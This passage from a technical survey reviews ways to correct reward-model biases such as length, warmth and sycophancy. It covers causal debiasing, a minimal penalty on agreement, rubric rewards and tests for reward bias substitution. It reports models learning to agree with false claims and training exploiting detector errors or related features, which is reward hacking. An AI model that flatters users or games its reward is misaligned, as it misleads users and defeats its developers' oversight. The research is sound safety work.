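The first term rewards features that preserve the text's content. The second keeps the features close to a distribution in which only $Z_S$ responds directly to the label. The third uses HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, to remove information about the label from $Z_C$. In the second stage, developers train a reward model that receives only $Z_C$.

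Ng and colleagues prove that the method can recover $Z_C$, up to a reversible recoding, if the spurious features vary enough with the label. Two values of the label are enough. The theorem does not establish whether $Z_C$ contains everything that makes an answer good. If better answers tend to be warmer, a method that keeps only features independent of warmth may discard part of what makes them better.

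A second theorem covers biases without a label. It assumes that each rater relies on a different set of features, that every rater uses all the relevant ones, and that no spurious feature influences every rater. The features common to all raters are then the relevant ones. This would help if some raters liked lists and others liked warmth, but not if all of them favoured agreement, because agreement would then be counted as relevant. The experiments tested only the version with a known label.

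### Why an inserted phrase is a weak test of sycophancy

Both DIR and CARD test sycophancy by inserting "Yes, you are right." at the beginning of answers. Li and colleagues added the phrase to some of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. In the hardest version, 70% of the affected pairs had the phrase in the chosen answer and 30% had it in the rejected one. The researchers then measured how often the reward model preferred the better answer, first on ordinary test pairs and then with the phrase added to the rejected answers:

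| Share of training data affected | Ordinary model, no phrase | Ordinary model, phrase added | DIR, no phrase | DIR, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 84.4% | 82.6% | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

DIR was more accurate in every row, but the phrase rarely caused errors even in the ordinary reward model, whose accuracy fell by only about 2 points in the first two rows.

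Ng and colleagues used trivia questions in which the user suggests an answer. In training, the phrase usually appeared in correct answers that agreed with a user who was right, and less often in wrong answers that agreed with a user who was wrong. They then varied how often each case occurred in the test data. At the least favourable of these settings, CARD was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. Both reward models used BERT, a small language model from 2018. CARD stayed within 5 points of a reward model trained without the phrase, so that model's accuracy can't have been much above 68% at the same setting.

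These experiments show that a reward model can learn to ignore a fixed string of words, which a simple text search could also remove. Natural agreement has no fixed wording, so no search could remove every endorsement of a false claim. For example, "Yes, the capital is Sydney" and "You've clearly thought about this, and Sydney is a reasonable choice" endorse the same error.

Inserting the phrase can also produce answers that no sycophantic model would give, such as "Yes, you are right. No, the capital is Canberra." A reward model that ignores the opening words passes the test on this answer, but may still prefer a false answer that supports the user. Ng and colleagues come closer to natural agreement, because their users state opinions and only agreeing answers contain the phrase. But their labels always favour the correct answer, so their experiment leaves out the main problem, raters who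 prefer agreement with a false claim.

### Adjusting DPO for confounders

A confounder influences both the answers and the raters' choices, so it can create a misleading association between them. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts DPO for confounders that the dataset records. In HH-RLHF, the confounder is whether workers were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. In a dataset of Reddit answers, it is the forum each question came from.

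The adjustment uses a standard formula from causal inference. If $u$ is the confounder and $L$ is the label, then the probability of a label if one could set the prompt and answers directly is

$$P\big(L\mid \text{do}(x,y_1,y_2)\big) = \sum_u P(L\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u).$$

To apply this, Le and colleagues insert each value of $u$ into the prompt as text and average the DPO loss over $K$ values:

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,u_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,u_k)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,u_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,u_k)}\right).$$

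The formula requires the raters' choices under every value of $u$, but the dataset contains each choice under only one. The loss uses that choice as the label for every value. If a worker judged a pair for harmlessness, the loss also counts that choice as a judgement of helpfulness, even though the worker might have chosen differently if asked about helpfulness. Training may therefore mostly teach the model to ignore the inserted text.

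The method predicted held-out preferences better than ordinary DPO in all six comparisons. With the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.5% on the Reddit data and from 60.2% to 62.9% on HH-RLHF. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. If so, the larger gain, on the Reddit data, is 15 pairs. When another model compared the trained models' answers with the datasets' chosen answers, the average win rate rose from 55.0% to 55.5% on the Reddit data but fell from 58.2% to 57.5% on HH-RLHF.

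Style does not fit easily into this method, because the warmth of an answer is part of the answer rather than a condition that existed before it. Le and colleagues exclude variables that arise after the prompt and answers, since adjusting for them can create new false associations. A more suitable variable for sycophancy would be whether the rater wrote the prompt. But averaging over raters who did and raters who didn't would not remove a preference for agreement that both groups share.

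### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction from their theory of how optimisation amplifies agreement. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is meant to keep the trained model from agreeing with false claims more often than the reference model does, while changing the result of training as little as possible.

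As before, $p$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, and training without a penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing answers and corrections. The penalty multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, so the new odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{m_0}.$$

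Agreement stays at $p$ when the second fraction equals 1. Solving for the penalty gives

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The maximum sets the penalty to zero when training would not raise agreement anyway.

In the earlier example, training with a beta of 1 raised agreement from 20% to 40%. There, $m_1 = e$ and $m_0 = 1$, so the smallest sufficient penalty is 1 point, which cancels the one-point advantage of agreeing answers and keeps agreement at 20%.

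To see why this is the smallest change, let $q$ be the rate of agreement of any model $\pi$, and $q^*$ the rate of the model $\pi^*$ that training produces without a penalty. The KL divergence between the two models splits into three parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = d(q\,\|\,q^*) + q\,D_{\text{agree}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{correct}}.$$

The first part compares the models' rates of agreement. The other two compare how the models distribute probability among agreeing answers and among corrections. A constant penalty lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so it leaves both distributions unchanged and the last two parts are zero. The first part is smallest when $q$ is as close to $q^*$ as the limit allows, at $q = p$. The corrected model therefore keeps everything it learned in training about which agreeing answers are better than other agreeing answers, and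 which corrections are better than other corrections.

When rewards vary, the required penalty depends on beta. In the earlier example, where one in ten agreeing answers was very bad and all corrections were equally good, weak optimisation needs no penalty, but the required penalty is 0.30 when beta is 1 and 0.39 when beta is 0.1. A developer who chose the penalty from average rewards alone would set it too low.

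The same formula works when a reward for warmth causes the increase in agreement. In the example with four answers about Australia's capital, that reward raised agreement from 40% to 54%. A penalty of 0.58 on agreement keeps it at 40%, while the share of warm answers still rises from 40% to 57%.

A reference model that agrees with 40% of false claims will still do so after training with the penalty. The penalty also requires a list of prompts in which the user is wrong and a reliable detector of agreement, and developers rarely have either. Without the list, the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an AI judge, a small classifier or a linear probe could detect agreement. But they warn that users often imply their views, that a neutral answer can resemble a soft endorsement, and that optimisation may exploit the detector's errors.

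Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers in the first example. With a beta of 1, the one-point penalty still holds agreement to 25%. With a beta of 0.1, agreement rises above 99%, because training concentrates on the agreeing answers that the detector misses. A detector that seems adequate when tested on ordinary answers may therefore fail once a model is trained against it.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in a complete training run. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. This result supports the general idea of a penalty, but it does not show that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. Shapira and colleagues leave that question to future work.

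### Rewards built from a rubric

A reward model could also score each behaviour separately from the start. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave, into a rubric of 329 items. Examples include overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of the items in their experiments. An AI judge scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

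$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y).$$

An ordinary reward model also computes a weighted sum of features, but here every feature has a name, so developers can read and change its weight. To set the initial weights, the researchers asked a language model to rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to its rankings. They repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each time, the same model acted as judge, produced the rankings and was trained.

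The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings had therefore favoured sycophantic answers, or something that accompanied them. In an ordinary reward model, this preference would have been hidden among unlabelled features.

To avoid confusing sycophancy with warmth, the revised rubric defines it as a change in the model's substantive judgement in response to the user's opinion. The judge checks for this by obtaining a second answer to the same prompt with the opinion removed. An early version of the rubric looked for signs such as praise, which can be deserved.

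To test the effect of changing the weight, the researchers asked models to rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments on a five-point scale. The user said they liked or disliked the text, and the researchers measured sycophancy as the difference between the average ratings in the two cases. They fine-tuned each model on the candidate answer with the highest reward for each training prompt. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference for all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. At the strongest penalties, it was smaller than in the existing models used for comparison, but it didn't disappear. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to errors in the judge's scores.

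They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not receive negative weights and undesirable ones could not receive positive weights. Under this constraint, sycophancy itself can never increase the reward, even if the rankings favour it. The results were similar to those of the main experiments. However, the constraint alone is weaker than a deliberate penalty because it allows a weight of zero. Sycophancy itself would then have no effect on the reward, but other features that accompany it could still increase the reward.

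This is stronger evidence than the tests with an inserted phrase, because the researchers trained language models and measured changes in their judgements. But the test covers opinions about a text's quality, not false factual claims. The training was also relatively gentle, since the models learned from a fixed set of candidate answers and could not search for new ones that exploit the judge. Gaebler and colleagues note that stronger optimisation might lead to such exploitation, and that a behaviour missing from the rubric could become a new way to get a high reward.

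## Testing whether a correction removed the bias

A correction can stop a reward model from favouring one feature without improving the trained language model. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this failure reward bias substitution, in which training stops exploiting the corrected feature and exploits a related one instead. In their main experiment, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter, but the model also became more confident and got more trivia questions wrong. Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this problem because it appears in the answers the model writes after training.

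### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by adding up its length, confidence and accuracy, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only accuracy makes an answer better. A correction subtracts length from the score, leaving confidence plus accuracy. If the three features are unrelated in the benchmark answers, the correction looks perfect there, because the score no longer depends on length and still depends on confidence and accuracy exactly as before.

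The effect on a trained model depends on how the features go together in the reference model's answers. If they follow a joint normal distribution, removing the reward for length changes the average of another feature by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length. The table shows four reference models with a beta of 1. In all four, the correction lowers average length by 1:

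| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the reference model's short answers tend to be confident and its long ones accurate. The original reward for length therefore lowered confidence and raised accuracy, and removing it reversed both effects. A reward for warmth can raise agreement in the same way if the reference model's warmer answers also tend to agree more with the user.

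Lamparth and colleagues use an example like this to prove their impossibility result. The benchmark, the true reward, the reward model, the correction and beta are the same in all four cases, so any measure calculated from the benchmark answers must also be the same, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. Adding more benchmark answers or features does not change this.

In their version of the example, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls in the middle two cases. They still count this as a side effect because their definition includes any change in another spurious feature, up or down. Developers would usually welcome a fall in a second bias, so the direction of the change matters more in practice than the definition suggests.

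### What the theorems do and do not establish

Scores on fixed answers are informative, although the impossibility result shows that they cannot reveal some failures. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who added different amounts of label noise to the training data of ten reward models. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy therefore leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

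The proof also requires benchmark answers that do not come from the reference model. If the answers do come from that model, developers can estimate the result of training by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works poorly when optimisation is strong, because a few high-scoring answers receive nearly all the weight. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 answers give about as much information as 368 equally weighted ones when beta is 1, and about as much as 18 when beta is 0.5.

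Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling beta. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers had a one-point advantage, training with a beta of 1 raised agreement from 20% to 40%. If a correction for length also halved every score, agreement would rise only to 29%. The correction would seem to have reduced sycophancy when it had only weakened the training. This is a practical concern because Fein and colleagues found that their corrections generally narrowed the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers.

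A second theorem gives a test that is sufficient to identify which of the four outcomes has occurred. Developers compare a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, and measure the change in true quality and in every other spurious feature. The theorem assumes that developers know the true reward and which features are spurious, that training reaches the optimum, and that rewards and features are bounded. It also assumes that no feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed.

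This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the same measurements define the outcomes. It is mainly useful for deciding what to measure. It also applies to DPO and to corrections to the preference data, where developers can compare models trained with and without the change. For real experiments, the researchers replace exact zeros with margins of error.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

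Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in a real model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty and a beta of 0.02.

They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was correct. The AUROC measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the models' answers with "Are you sure?" and counted how often a correct answer became incorrect:

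| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

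A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the larger penalty worked. Training without a penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty probably caused the damage. The size of the damage is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy with the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

The evidence that training shifted from length to confidence is weaker. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty, but lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which uses extra tokens and which reward models tend to penalise anyway. They did not test whether confident wording contributed more to the reward after training, or count refusals, which could have lowered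 the accuracy score.

Other features may have changed too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) independently audited Skywork-Llama-8B and found that it rewards invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from an official. Miao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusal. That observation was qualitative, but it suggests that a length penalty's side effects can differ between models.

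Sycophancy showed no consistent trend. The researchers say that the original model's high rate left little room for an increase, although a rate of 0.65 could still have risen considerably. The test could also have missed a moderate increase, because the confidence intervals for no penalty and the larger penalty each extend about 0.06 either side of the average, which makes the difference between the two averages uncertain by roughly 0.08. The experiment also didn't measure whether shorter answers endorsed users' behaviour more often, as the link between length and endorsement in the Reddit data suggests they might.

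### Re-testing two corrections for length

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections by using the corrected reward models to select answers. The first, Fein and colleagues' method, removes a direction from the activations. The second, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length across many prompts, then subtracts the curve's value from each score.

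The second method can introduce a bias when different prompts call for answers of different lengths. Suppose a simple question has answers of 50 and 150 words that both score 0, and a harder one has answers of 250 and 350 words that both score 2. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but the best-fit line across all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation to zero, but it also puts the longer answer to each question 0.8 points behind the shorter one, so a reward model would now always pick the shorter one.

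For the re-test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked their favourite. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, the correction by Huang and colleagues reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The next table gives the results for each reward model, including its accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The win rate compares the selected answers with those that the uncorrected reward model chose, after an adjustment for length, so 50% means no change:

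| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | After | Win rate | Mathematics accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

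The correction reduced the length bias within prompts for two reward models and increased it for three. After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter answers on general instructions. On mathematics problems, the same four preferred longer answers more strongly than any of them had before. The correlation across all prompts was near zero, so it did not reveal either result.

Most of the effects on quality were small. The clearest loss was in AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The win rates all stayed within 2 points of 50%, but they are imperfectly adjusted for length, so a change in answer length alone might move them slightly.

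Fein and colleagues' method brought the correlations within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on general instructions. Four of the models had win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, but AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped to 46.2%, lower than with the other correction. A smaller length bias therefore did not guarantee better answers.

The comparison slightly favours this method. It learns its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, so it targets the correlation that matters for selection. Two of its inventors also led the re-test. They used one setting of the other method for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues had done. Tuning that method might have improved its results. Neither re-test measured confidence or sycophancy, so the researchers could not tell if the losses came from bias substitution or overcorrection.

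### The survey of published corrections

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the re-test. Twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not track a stated list of other features. The other thirteen did not measure how true quality changed after training or selection. No study measured confidence in the answers that training or selection produced.

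Many of the corrections in the survey may have worked, and the standard is hard to meet because it requires listing the spurious features and measuring each one. But good results on fixed answers cannot show whether a correction removed the bias. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports higher accuracy on pairs in which the better answer is shorter or has fewer exclamation marks, with no loss of overall performance. This is a useful test of whether the reward model relies less on those features, but it doesn't test what a language model would learn from the corrected scores.

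### A test plan for a style correction

A developer who has corrected a reward model's preference for warmth could test the correction as follows. The plan adapts the recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues to sycophancy:

1. Before training, list the features to track and decide how large a change in each would matter.
2. Train copies of one starting model on the original reward and on the corrected reward, with the same prompts, beta and random seeds. Best-of-N selection is a cheaper first check, but it can only choose among answers that the starting model already writes.
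3. Repeat the comparison with a reference model from a different family. Ideally, warmth and agreement should go together strongly in one reference model and weakly in the other.
4. Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, and repeat the comparison with the scores rescaled to the same spread. This shows whether the correction merely weakened training.
5. Apply the correction at partial strength as well. If half strength improves quality and full strength reduces it, the correction was too strong. If every strength reduces quality, it has probably removed something useful.
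6. If the correction was fitted to data, fit it again to answers from another source, such as human comparisons instead of AI judgements, and check whether the outcome changes.

Each trained model then needs measurements of several properties:

| Property | Suggested measurement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Open-ended and multiple-choice questions |
| Length | Average tokens, compared on the same prompts |
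| Confidence | Stated probabilities compared with correctness, and hedging in ordinary answers |
| Agreement with false claims | Questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer |
| Yielding to pressure | Challenges such as "Are you sure?" |
| Biased feedback | Ratings of the same work when the user says they like or dislike it |
| Social sycophancy | Endorsement and emotional validation in personal advice |
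| Excessive disagreement | Questions in which the user is right |

The sycophancy measures should remain separate. In the Tülu 3 experiment by Blank and colleagues, two kinds of sycophancy moved in opposite directions, and an average could have hidden both changes. The test in the last row of the table is meant to detect a model that simply contradicts everyone.

The judge of answer quality should be independent of the reward model, since a judge with the same biases would approve answers that exploit them. For factual questions, the judge should be shown only the model's claim, as in the proposed experiment on warmth and agreement.

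Four seeds may be too few. If most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs, halving the margin of error requires four times as many runs, so detecting a change of 4 percentage points in the "Are you sure?" test, instead of about 8, would take roughly 16 seeds per setting. Selecting answers with best-of-N first would help developers decide which corrections are worth that many runs.

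### What the plan would miss

The plan can detect side effects only in the features it measures. A correction for warmth might lead the model to invent citations or use more jargon, and neither would appear in the table. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming success only for the measured features. Automated searches for reward-model biases can help developers find more features to add to the list, but they still have to measure those features in the trained model.

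Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. A model might agree more with false medical claims and less with false historical ones, with no change in its overall rate of agreement. Separate results for each subject and user group would reveal some of these cases, though dividing the data makes each estimate less precise.

Developers don't know the true reward for personal advice, and one judge may consider a change in emotional validation an improvement while another considers it a loss. Developers can use the plan to record that the change happened, but they can't use the sufficiency theorem to classify it without an agreed measure of quality.

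Two reference models are also a small sample. The same correction may work differently on a third model, or after further training changes which features occur together. Short test prompts may miss behaviour that develops over a long conversation, such as a model gradually accepting a user's mistaken beliefs.
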